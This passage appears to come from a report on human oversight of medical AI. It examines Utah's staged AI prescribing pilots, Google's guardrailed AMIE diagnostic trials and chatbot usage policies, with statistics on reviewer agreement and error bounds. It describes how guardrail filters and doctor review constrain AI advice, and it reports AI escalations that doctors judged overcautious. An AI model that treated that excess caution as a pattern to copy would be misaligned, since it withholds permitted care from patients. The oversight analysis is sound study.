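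Screening programmes also find out later who had cancer. Biopsies confirm the cancers that radiologists find, and Swedish researchers can look up later diagnoses in a cancer registry. A chatbot company usually has no record of what happened to its users. If someone asks about chest pain and never writes again, they may have recovered, seen a doctor or died. Even a known outcome may not show whether the advice was right, since people can recover after bad advice or get worse after good advice.

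MASAI needed about 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare. A popular chatbot could easily collect 100,000 conversations, but they would reveal little without data on outcomes. The conversations would also cover thousands of different questions. Answers could be good on average but dangerous on a topic such as drug doses in pregnancy, so each type of question would need its own sample.

Open-ended advice is also harder to retest when the software changes. The final MASAI results appeared more than four years after the trial began, and in PRAIM, Vara updated its AI models three times within 20 months. Lång and colleagues planned to store the MASAI mammograms so that researchers could run newer software on them and compare its scores with the known outcomes. Researchers can't replay an advice conversation in the same way, because a newer chatbot might ask the patient a different second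 question, and there would be no record of her answer.

Some advice is more like screening than open conversation. Renewing a stable patient's prescription is a fairly narrow decision, and pharmacy and hospital records can show some of what happens afterwards. Withdrawing doctors in stages, as Utah is trying to do, is therefore more plausible for renewals than for a chatbot that answers whatever its users ask.

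## Utah's staged withdrawal of doctors from AI prescribing

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions, and in October it let another company's system write new ones for acne. In both pilots, doctors start by approving every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. If the results are good enough, they move to checking prescriptions afterwards, and then to checking only a sample. Garfield's founder plans a similar change for his debt letters, but Utah published its stages in advance and has released some early results.

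### A promise not to enforce the licensing rules

Utah allows only licensed people to prescribe, and it did not change that law for its pilots. Instead, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, negotiates "regulatory mitigation agreements" that relax existing rules for one product for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office must work with the agency that regulates the industry to grant such an agreement.

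Doctronic, which runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, was the first company to get an agreement for AI prescribing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) still has "draft" in its title, but the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises in the agreement not to enforce named rules, including the one against unlicensed practice, when Doctronic's AI authorises a prescription renewal within agreed limits. The division makes a similar promise to any doctor whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber.

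Everything else stays in force, including privacy law and a patient's right to sue. Doctronic loses its protection if it breaks the terms, and either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time. The initial term was 12 months and could be extended once by up to 12 more.

Utah can't waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The agency could change its mind, so Utah's approval doesn't fully protect the pilots.

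### What Doctronic's AI may renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs that the AI may renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, says the pilot excludes pain drugs, but the list includes ibuprofen and celecoxib. The list ranges from vitamin E and melatonin to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, with which a mistake can cause a stroke or a serious bleed.

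A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and queries Surescripts, a prescription network, for anything more recent. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor takes over.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and overdue blood tests.
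4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI sends the renewal to the pharmacy, marked as AI-generated. If they don't, or if they conflict, it escalates the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pilot combines expert checks with query restrictions. For example, the AI isn't allowed to prescribe a higher dose to a patient who may need one because her blood pressure has risen.

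### The case for access and cost

Doctronic's proposal cites a finding that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The company also uses survey data, quoted in Medical Economics (2026), that put the average wait for a new-patient appointment in major US cities at about 26 days. Someone who runs out of a blood pressure drug may stop taking it. An AI renewal costs $4, according to Becker's, while the proposal prices Doctronic's own video visits at $39.

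In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle claims that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, and that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. He counts patients' inability to afford medicine as part of that friction, but a quick renewal doesn't fix that.

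Nobody has yet measured how much the pilot helps. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. It had heard anecdotes about round-the-clock service, support for several languages and more thorough medical histories. Whether the benefits justify the risk depends on the share of users who would otherwise have gone without their medicine. For them, even a renewal system that makes some errors might be safer than going without, but someone whose own doctor would have renewed the prescription the next morning gains little to offset the risk.

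### Doctronic's three phases

In the first phase, a doctor reviews every decision for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives anything. In the second, the AI sends renewals for the next 1,000 patients directly to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. In the third, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and the company analyses escalated cases every quarter.

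The signed agreement requires reviews for 250 patients in total, then a full review of the next 1,000 in the second phase. Some published accounts differ. Becker's and *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a guide by the law firm Dinsmore, both describe 250 reviews for each class of drug. The agreement lists nine classes, so that would mean 2,250 reviews before release. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a 10% sample.

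With 250 patients and 192 drugs, there are only about 1.3 patients per drug. Some patients will renew several medicines, but most reviews will be of popular drugs, so the AI could leave the first phase before any doctor has checked how it handles the rarer ones. The per-class version would have been safer for the blood thinners, which belong to a class of five drugs.

The agreement also lists the relevant measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing score for any of them. The state set stricter terms for Legion, another company that renews prescriptions with AI. The Utah Department of Commerce requires over 98% agreement in Legion's first 250 requests and over 99% in the next 1,000. Legion's system must also hand a patient to a clinician immediately at certain "hard stops", including pregnancy, suicidality and signs of mania.

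Doctronic has a financial reason to want the later phases. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a three-minute review costs $7.50, nearly twice the $4 fee. Reviewing one renewal in ten would lower the average cost to 75 cents per renewal.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or overdue lab work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information before approving the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

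The percentages are easier to compare when scaled to 1,000 requests, although the pilot had handled far fewer:

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor would renew | 43 |
| Neither doctor would renew yet | 22 |
| **AI escalated to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed with the escalation | 193 |
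| Doctor found it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because second doctors reviewed only the cases in which the first doctor objected. Their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the state had required both doctors to agree with the system, the rate could not have been higher than 91%. The second doctors dismissed about two-thirds of the objections they reviewed, so doctors evidently differ a good deal on what a safe renewal needs, and a second doctor might also have objected to some of the 655 approvals.

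The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They know the product, but they work for a company that needs high agreement to reach the next phase. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has since started an independent review.

Before the pilot, Doctronic had advertised a figure of 99.2%, from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits that its two founders co-wrote. The study compared the AI's conclusions with those of the clinicians who saw the patients. Treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of cases, but the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%, and the study did not cover renewals. However, in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a spokesperson for Utah's commerce department presents the 99.2% as the rate at which the AI's prescription recommendations matched those of doctors. When Doctronic's doctors reviewed actual renewals, the match rate was 91%. The two figures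 cover different tasks and define a match differently, so the drop doesn't mean that the AI got worse, but the 99.2% should never have been used as evidence about renewals.

Utah said in its updates that it had received no reports of serious incidents in the first three months, and that the company's analysis rated no disagreement between the AI and a doctor above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers found ways a user acting in bad faith might exploit the system, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

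Adam Oskowitz, the company's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that it knows which escalations were overcautious. In the state's data sheet, the office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it isn't in a hurry to reduce it. The office's approach seems better. The 87 overcautious escalations took up some of patients' time, but a looser system would probably also approve some of the 193 cases that doctors thought it was right to escalate. The agreement rate from the first five months was measured before tuning, so the count of reviewed cases ought to restart after any large change.

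Even in the third phase, doctors would keep a sizeable share of the work. If the AI still escalated 28% of requests, doctors would see 280 of every 1,000, plus 36 to 72 sampled renewals, and their caseload would fall by about two-thirds.

### The licensing board's demand for suspension

In April 2026, eleven members of the state's medical board asked for the program's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It also objected on medical grounds that a refill is also a reassessment, in which a clinician adjusts the dose, looks for side effects and interactions, and asks whether the drug still works. It warned that patients who keep refilling without a reassessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

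In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. The clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it.

The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing replied that practising doctors had vetted the pilot, that the AI screens for the things the board listed, and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. It said the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor was approving every renewal. It also reminded the board that its role is advisory and that it should take such positions in public meetings.

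The reply is convincing about the first phase, but the board was worried about what happens when doctors stop approving each renewal, and the state could only promise to look at the data before that happens. The board's medical argument also has a weakness, because it compares the AI with a careful reassessment. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions may be more thorough than what some patients get now. It would be more useful to compare the AI with ordinary renewals, including their errors, but neither side had figures for those.

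The board gained some influence. Fierce Healthcare reports that the office has set up a joint working group with the board. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state later dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions and the other October pilots

On 5 October 2026 the state announced a new group of health pilots and, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, partnerships with third-party evaluators. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the pilots would test whether technology can widen access without replacing medical judgement.

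Nolla Health's program goes furthest, because its AI issues a patient's first prescription without an earlier diagnosis by a doctor. Adults with mild to moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their face. The AI scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. The program excludes patients who have severe acne, are pregnant, have a weakened immune system or need pills, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

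| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, two doctors per case |
| Retrospective review | Next 1,000 patients, every decision | Next 400 patients, every prescription |
| Sampled review | 5–10% of renewals a month | At least 10% of prescriptions a month |

Nolla's early stages are much shorter. Its chief executive argues that the drugs are low-risk. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some of the drugs are already sold without a prescription. That is a fair reason for a smaller trial. Nolla must also report harmful reactions to the state within 24 hours, and a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. HealthDay reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the board before getting approval.

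Nolla puts the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah at 61 days and says 11 counties have none, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. The app costs about $5 a month, while a dermatologist visit costs $150 to $300. But custom-mixed medicine adds about $50 a month, so a patient who uses it for six months pays about $330, and the app's advantage for her is mostly the shorter wait.

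August AI will use its software to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Expect Fitness will offer virtual pelvic floor therapy to women with incontinence, pelvic pain or problems after childbirth. Both need the regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight.

### What 100 or 250 good cases can show

Suppose Nolla had to reach 95% agreement with its reviewers and miss no hard stop before leaving the first stage. If it agrees with the doctors in 95 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true agreement rate is roughly 89% to 98%. This test would keep out poor systems but couldn't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one, because an AI with a true rate of only 90% would still have about a 6% chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 97% would have about an 8% chance of failing.

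Doctronic's 91% agreement rate is similarly imprecise. If its AI had recommended renewals for 180 patients (72% of 250), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 94%. Legion's tighter threshold of more than 98% in 250 requests requires at least 246 agreements, which would suggest a true rate of about 96% or better.

Serious harm is rarer than disagreement, so it takes more cases to rule out. If a fraction *p* of prescriptions leads to a serious event, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest *p* that remains plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

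$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is where the "three divided by the threshold" in Lijo's rule for audits comes from.

| Cases without a serious event | Highest plausible true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first phase) | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two phases) | 0.24% |

A rate of 1.2% would be alarming for blood pressure tablets, and 250 clean cases are too few to rule it out. The true rate may well be close to zero, but showing that would take more cases.

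Doctors who checked AI-drafted replies to patients caught only a third of serious errors. If Utah's reviewers caught the same share, each upper limit on the rate of serious errors would triple, and the rate could be as high as 3.6% even if reviewers found no serious errors in 250 cases.

The test is weakest on hard stops, because few patients trigger one. If five of the first 100 patients had a condition that should stop the AI, and it caught all five, it might still miss up to 45% of such cases in the long run. Running the system on a few hundred invented patients who all have a reason to be stopped would be a faster way to fix this than recruiting more ordinary patients. Nolla's medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For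 Acne In This US State* reports over 96% agreement with doctors in Nolla's internal tests. It would be useful to know how many of those cases should have ended in a hard stop.

Sampling protects patients even less. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 500 was dangerous, a 10% sample would have a 19% chance of including at least one of that month's two dangerous renewals. The doctors would need about 15 months to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and by then the AI would have sent out about 30. Doctors can use the sample to check that the overall error rate hasn't risen. Stopping individual mistakes in the later phases depends on the AI's own escalations, on pharmacists and on patients who notice that something is wrong.

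### Why agreement with a doctor is not a good outcome

Even a perfect agreement rate between doctors and the AI would not show whether patients did well. In the five-month results, doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys, the AI and the doctor would both approve the drug, and the case would count as a success.

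One remedy would be to give the system the patient's medical record. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered making this a condition of the pilot. It weighed the advantages of having the record against the information that prescribers across the US routinely use to renew prescriptions. That is a reasonable way to judge whether the AI is worse than current practice, but even if doctors often work without the record too, the AI and its reviewer still lack the same information.

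The rate of agreement between the AI and clinicians can also understate the AI's performance. In Doctronic's urgent-care study, expert reviewers preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of the cases where it differed from the clinician's. Each of those cases would count against the AI in a measure of agreement. Such a measure also gives a minor dispute over a missing lab result the same weight as a dangerous drug interaction, so the state's additional risk rating of each disagreement is useful.

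To find out whether the AI's renewals are safe, the state would need to follow patients after the pharmacy fills the prescription. It could compare their hospital visits, side effects and missed doses with those of similar people who renewed through a doctor. State officials have said they will track adherence and safety outcomes, according to Medical Economics. Under a law amended in 2026, the office must also report the findings of its pilots to a legislative committee before 30 November each year. A few hundred patients on dozens of drugs probably won't have enough hospital visits for a meaningful comparison, so the AI may reach the sampling phase before anyone knows whether its renewals are safe.

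### Liability, wider scope and a licence for AI

The agreement leaves injured patients free to sue, and Becker's reports that Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) argues that this insurance closes the gap in accountability. According to TechTarget, Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello finds in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. Her point is stronger because an insurer pays only once someone has established that the insured is liable. A patient would have to show that software fell below a standard written for people. The named doctor may never have seen the patient's file, and the state has promised not to discipline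 the doctor for it.

Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted system without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its first list for safety, but hopes to add them, including GLP-1s for diabetes. Nolla is exploring birth control, and its medical adviser would like to accept patients from the age of 13. Either change would be a substantial extension of what the doctors reviewed. The agreement gives the state some control, because Doctronic can't renew a drug that isn't on the list and any change to its proposal needs written approval. It is less clear whether an update to the underlying model would trigger a new round of reviews. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to the staged design itself, in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

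Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes licensing the AI instead of making case-by-case deals. In *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar* (2026), he calls Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". TechTarget reports that he argues AI tools increasingly work like clinicians and should meet common standards for readiness to practise, just as standard training and licensing once protected patients from unproven doctors.

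Utah's agreements support part of his case, because Legion has to meet a pass mark and Doctronic, which offers a similar service, does not. Under a common standard, patients with the same prescription would get the same protection whichever company they used, and a board with medical expertise would presumably set the threshold before launch.

A licence designed for people would still fit software badly. A doctor's judgement changes slowly, so passing an exam one year is some evidence of competence the next, but a company can replace its model overnight. The licence would have to cover a particular version and list of drugs, with a new test for each major change. Discipline would also work differently. When a careless doctor is suspended, that doctor's patients can go elsewhere, but suspending an AI that renews prescriptions across a state would stop the service for everyone at once, including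 people who chose it because they couldn't get an appointment.

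## Google's AMIE: no advice to the patient until a doctor approves it

In Utah's pilots, once enough early reviews have gone well, the AI may act before a doctor checks its work. Google has tested a stricter arrangement in a research project called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). The AI interviews the patient but may not say what is wrong or what to do until a doctor approves the answer. This combines a query restriction during the conversation with review before release afterwards. Google tested this version with actors playing patients. Real patients at a Boston clinic used a later version, which worked under different rules.

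### Three agents and a doctor

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe the restricted version, guardrailed AMIE. It runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, and divides the work among three "agents", each with its own instructions:

1. The dialogue agent takes the patient's history. It asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family, privately lists possible diagnoses, and asks more questions to tell them apart. It then summarises what it has heard, invites corrections and explains that a doctor will review the case.
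2. The guardrail agent reads every reply before the patient sees it. If it finds individualised advice, it rewrites the reply. It gets at most three attempts, because the patient is waiting.
3. After the chat, the note agent writes up the case in the four parts doctors normally use: the patient's account, measurements, assessment and plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps.

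A doctor then sees the transcript, note and draft message on one screen and can edit the note and the message. She either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The dialogue agent also has instructions not to give advice, but Vedadi and colleagues thought this was not enough. Worried patients press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give them one.

The doctor reviews each case separately from the chat, so she doesn't have to be free when the patient is. A patient could describe symptoms at midnight, and the doctor could review the case the next morning.

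### Where individualised advice begins

Vedadi and colleagues count a diagnosis as individualised medical advice if it is fitted to the person and based on an interpretation of their symptoms, history or test results. They also count any recommendation fitted to the person's needs, whether for a treatment, medicine, lifestyle change, test or referral. This definition is so broad that AMIE is not even allowed to tell a patient to get a blood test.

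In one trial conversation, a patient reported a blood pressure reading, and AMIE replied that a more detailed log of readings would be helpful. The evaluator did not consider this definite advice, though it comes close to recommending a test. One of the human doctors in the trial clearly did give advice before the supervising doctor had seen the case, telling a pregnant patient who took epilepsy medicine that blood work was on its way and that it was important to adjust the dose.

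Some replies are harder to classify as information or advice. A patient who had miscarried asked a nurse practitioner what "complete mole" meant in her pathology report. The nurse practitioner explained the condition, mentioned its association with cancer, and said that someone should be monitoring the patient's hormone level. Most of that is textbook information, but the comment about monitoring tells this patient what care she needs. The evaluator did not rate the reply as definite advice.

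Google needed labelled examples to build the filter, so three medical students rated 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. They agreed only 80% of the time. The final labels came from the two students who agreed with each other most, and the filter matched those labels on 96% of turns.

Conversations run about 13 turns, so an error rate of 4% per turn would produce at least one misjudged turn in about 41% of them if the errors were independent. Some of these errors would be false alarms, which would only make the reply to the patient vaguer. The dialogue agent also avoids most advice before the filter checks its replies, so far fewer conversations should actually contain advice. But the 96% accuracy figure combines false alarms with missed advice, and a hospital would need the rate of missed advice separately.

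### The trial with patient actors

The trial used 60 invented cases, half of them involving conditions that British guidance expects a physician assistant to handle independently. Actors played each patient three times by text chat: once with AMIE, once with a doctor with about five years' experience or less, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians had to follow AMIE's rule against giving advice and wrote their own notes and draft messages.

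Twenty more experienced doctors reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the chat. A separate panel of doctors then rated the results.

| Share of the 60 cases | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the rule against advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Definitely gave advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
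| Reviewing doctor sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewing doctor's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Panel rated overall quality after review favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The restriction mostly worked. In six of AMIE's 60 chats, the evaluator thought AMIE might have given advice, but in none did the evaluator think it definitely had. Only one evaluator judged each chat, which is a weakness given how often the medical students disagreed.

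AMIE also took fuller histories. Each case came with a list of warning signs worth asking about, and AMIE covered 64% of them, while the two human groups covered 40% and 52%. All three groups did worse on treatment plans. AMIE's plans included 38.5% of the steps in the answer key, and the human groups' included about a third.

An automated rater produced the figures for correct diagnoses and treatment steps. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind AMIE, so it may have favoured AMIE's way of writing. But the human panel also preferred AMIE's diagnoses.

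Vedadi and colleagues warn that the set-up probably understates what clinicians can do, so the results don't show that AMIE is a better clinician than these doctors. Doctors learn to form and discuss a diagnosis while they take a history, but here they had to avoid doing so. They had no training in the unfamiliar procedure and couldn't see or examine the patient. Google also funded the study and employed the researchers.

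### When the doctor's edits made the diagnosis worse

The reviewing doctors' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in four of the 60 cases, made it worse in 13 and left its quality unchanged in the other 43. Review generally improved the human clinicians' diagnoses. Edits to AMIE's treatment plans tended to worsen the choice of tests and improve the follow-up arrangements.

In this trial, the reviewers appear to have replaced good answers with worse ones, which is a more serious problem than missing most errors but leaving good answers alone.

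The doctors' edits may not have done real damage. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur by chance about one time in 20. AMIE's diagnoses also started with high ratings, which left more room to fall than to rise. Some edits served purposes that a diagnosis score doesn't measure, such as shortening AMIE's long notes or telling the patient when to seek urgent care.

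The doctors seem to have been better at correcting factual mistakes. AMIE's notes contained made-up or misremembered details at a rate of 12.5%, similar to or lower than the human groups' rates. In one case, AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked gallbladder inflammation too low. Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewing doctors consistently corrected such details. That would be much better than in Biro's study, where doctors caught a third of the errors in drafted replies, but the finding comes from a qualitative reading of the edits, not a measured catch rate.

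The trial therefore gives little support for having a doctor rewrite AMIE's diagnoses, but more for having her check the note against the transcript, add safety warnings and decide whether someone needs to see the patient. The reviewing doctors found their options for that last decision too restrictive, because they could only send the message or request a follow-up. In interviews, they asked for other options, such as phoning the patient, ordering a test or sending an ambulance.

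### How much doctor time the review saves

Reviewing an AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full consultation by text had taken doctors in an earlier AMIE study. At that rate, a doctor could review about five cases in the time it takes to hold three consultations.

The saving is useful but may not carry over to a clinic. The two times come from separate studies, and much of a text consultation is spent typing and waiting for replies. Doctors who talk to their patients may work faster, which would shrink the saving. AMIE's cases also took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians', probably because its notes were longer. Doctors described the editing as mentally demanding.

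Since most edits to the diagnosis didn't help, a hospital might tell its doctors to read and approve it without rewriting. This would save time, but the doctors could start approving whatever they see.

### The Boston clinic study

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AMIE with real patients. The study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. One hundred adults completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. There was no comparison group.

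This version of AMIE ran on newer Gemini models. At the end of the chat, it told patients about possible diagnoses and, if they asked, next steps to discuss with their doctor, without waiting for a doctor's approval. It presented both as possibilities, with disclaimers. A doctor watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it for any of four reasons: a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, potential clinical harm, or a request from the patient. After each chat, the same doctor spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

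The supervisors stopped none of the chats but commented in three cases. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

The clinic then compared AMIE's list of possible diagnoses with the patients' records eight weeks after the appointment. The list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended, and AMIE's first choice was right for 55. Other doctors, who weren't told which answers were AMIE's, found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's own clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had more information than AMIE, because they received its transcript and also had the patient's records and could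 examine the patient.

In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians completed, they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript before the appointment. A hospital that relied on those clinicians to correct AMIE would have had no check in those cases.

### What live monitoring would cost

Brodeur and colleagues call the live monitoring resource-intensive. The supervisor has to be present for the whole conversation, including the pauses while the patient types. Supervisors noted that chats with older patients often ran long. Many patients also needed help setting up the call.

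If a chat takes 20 minutes, the set-up and debrief take another five, and a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, monitoring costs $62.50 per patient. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period, so monitoring a chat before each one would have taken 605 hours and cost about $91,000, without replacing any of the appointments.

A service with a million conversations a month would need about 2,600 full-time doctors to watch them live, or about 1,250 to review each case afterwards at 12 minutes per case. These workloads are invented, but they show why live monitoring suits an early trial better than a large service. Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, falls between the two. A doctor has 15 minutes to rate each of its replies and can edit them or take over the conversation. The doctor doesn't have to follow the conversation live, but someone must be on duty whenever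 the service is open.

### What 100 supervised chats cannot establish

By the same calculation as for Utah's pilots, 100 chats without a stop are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The count also depends on the supervisors noticing the danger, and nobody tested how reliably they did.

Without a control group, the study can't show whether AMIE made appointments shorter, diagnoses better or patients safer. Clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful in 75% of their surveys, but they may have done just as well with an ordinary questionnaire. Google's *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) acknowledges that the study supports no numerical claim about AMIE's benefits over usual care and says that larger controlled studies will follow.

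The study's most serious gap is that it could not show whether AMIE would send a real patient to an emergency department in time. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and no participant had to go to an emergency department. The study also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Two of the three supervisors' comments concerned possible emergencies, which is a reason to test how AMIE handles emergencies before removing the supervisor.

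The screening also let through two people with excluded problems, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health, out of the 114 who started a chat. When booking, both had given a reason that differed from what they wanted to discuss. A service that excludes patients by their stated complaint will miss some who should be excluded.

The patients also knew a doctor was watching, which probably discouraged them from testing AMIE's limits or arguing with it over something they had read online. This version of AMIE discussed diagnoses before the appointment, so the study provides no evidence of how real patients would react to a chatbot that refuses to discuss them.

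### What the patient loses by waiting

One of the actors in the 2025 trial played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. Near the end of the chat, she said she had vomited twice the week before and that the vomit looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. AMIE replied that this could be significant. It then told her that it couldn't recommend tests, and that a doctor would review her case and email her instructions.

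AMIE's draft message recommended an urgent camera examination of her stomach. The reviewing doctor added that if the vomiting returned before then, particularly with blood or severe pain, she should go straight to hospital. A real patient would have received this valuable warning only with the email. If she had started bleeding in the meantime, the restriction would have kept back the advice she needed most. The nurse practitioner who handled the same case also ended the chat without a warning, so the problem lies in the rule as well as the AI.

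The obvious remedy is to exempt emergency warnings from the filter. When a patient reports a symptom on a set list, AMIE could immediately show a fixed, doctor-approved warning and alert a doctor on duty. Legion's prescribing AI in Utah already has similar hard stops. Some people would go to hospital unnecessarily, but patients who report none of these symptoms could still wait for the normal review. The exemption would work only if AMIE asked about the right symptoms, and in the trial it missed about a third of the listed warning signs.

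Waiting has drawbacks even when the case isn't urgent. The same patient asked whether she might have cancer, and AMIE said it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. Its draft message later listed stomach cancer as a less likely explanation. She would have read that alone, in an email, with no chance to ask AMIE how unlikely it was. The Boston patients, by contrast, could keep asking about their possible diagnoses until they chose to end the chat. A worried patient can also paste her symptoms into another chatbot while she waits.

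The actors preferred AMIE to the human clinicians, rating it higher for empathy and listening. Their ratings are weak evidence of how patients would feel about waiting for a doctor to approve the advice, since the actors weren't ill and had been told not to expect a diagnosis.

How much the delay matters depends on what the patient would have done otherwise. An approved answer the next day is a great improvement for a patient who faces a three-week wait for an appointment. But if the patient could have had an unreviewed answer immediately, the doctor's review adds a day's wait, and the trial suggests that it would probably not have improved the diagnosis. The wait is then worthwhile mainly if the doctor adds a warning or decides to see the patient in person.

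## What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid, and what their chatbots answer

OpenAI and Anthropic both have usage policies that require a professional's involvement in certain medical and legal advice. These policies mainly affect businesses that build services on the companies' models. The companies' own chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, answer the public directly, so a patient waiting for a doctor to approve AMIE's advice can describe the same symptoms to either chatbot and get an answer in seconds.

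### OpenAI's rule and the rumour of a ban

OpenAI reworded its policies in October 2025, and the new text barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. ChatGPT kept drafting contracts. When FindLaw asked for one between a writer and an agent, ChatGPT wrote it and added a note recommending a legal professional. A rumour had spread that ChatGPT would stop giving legal and medical advice, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that some lawyers celebrated the new text as an outright ban.

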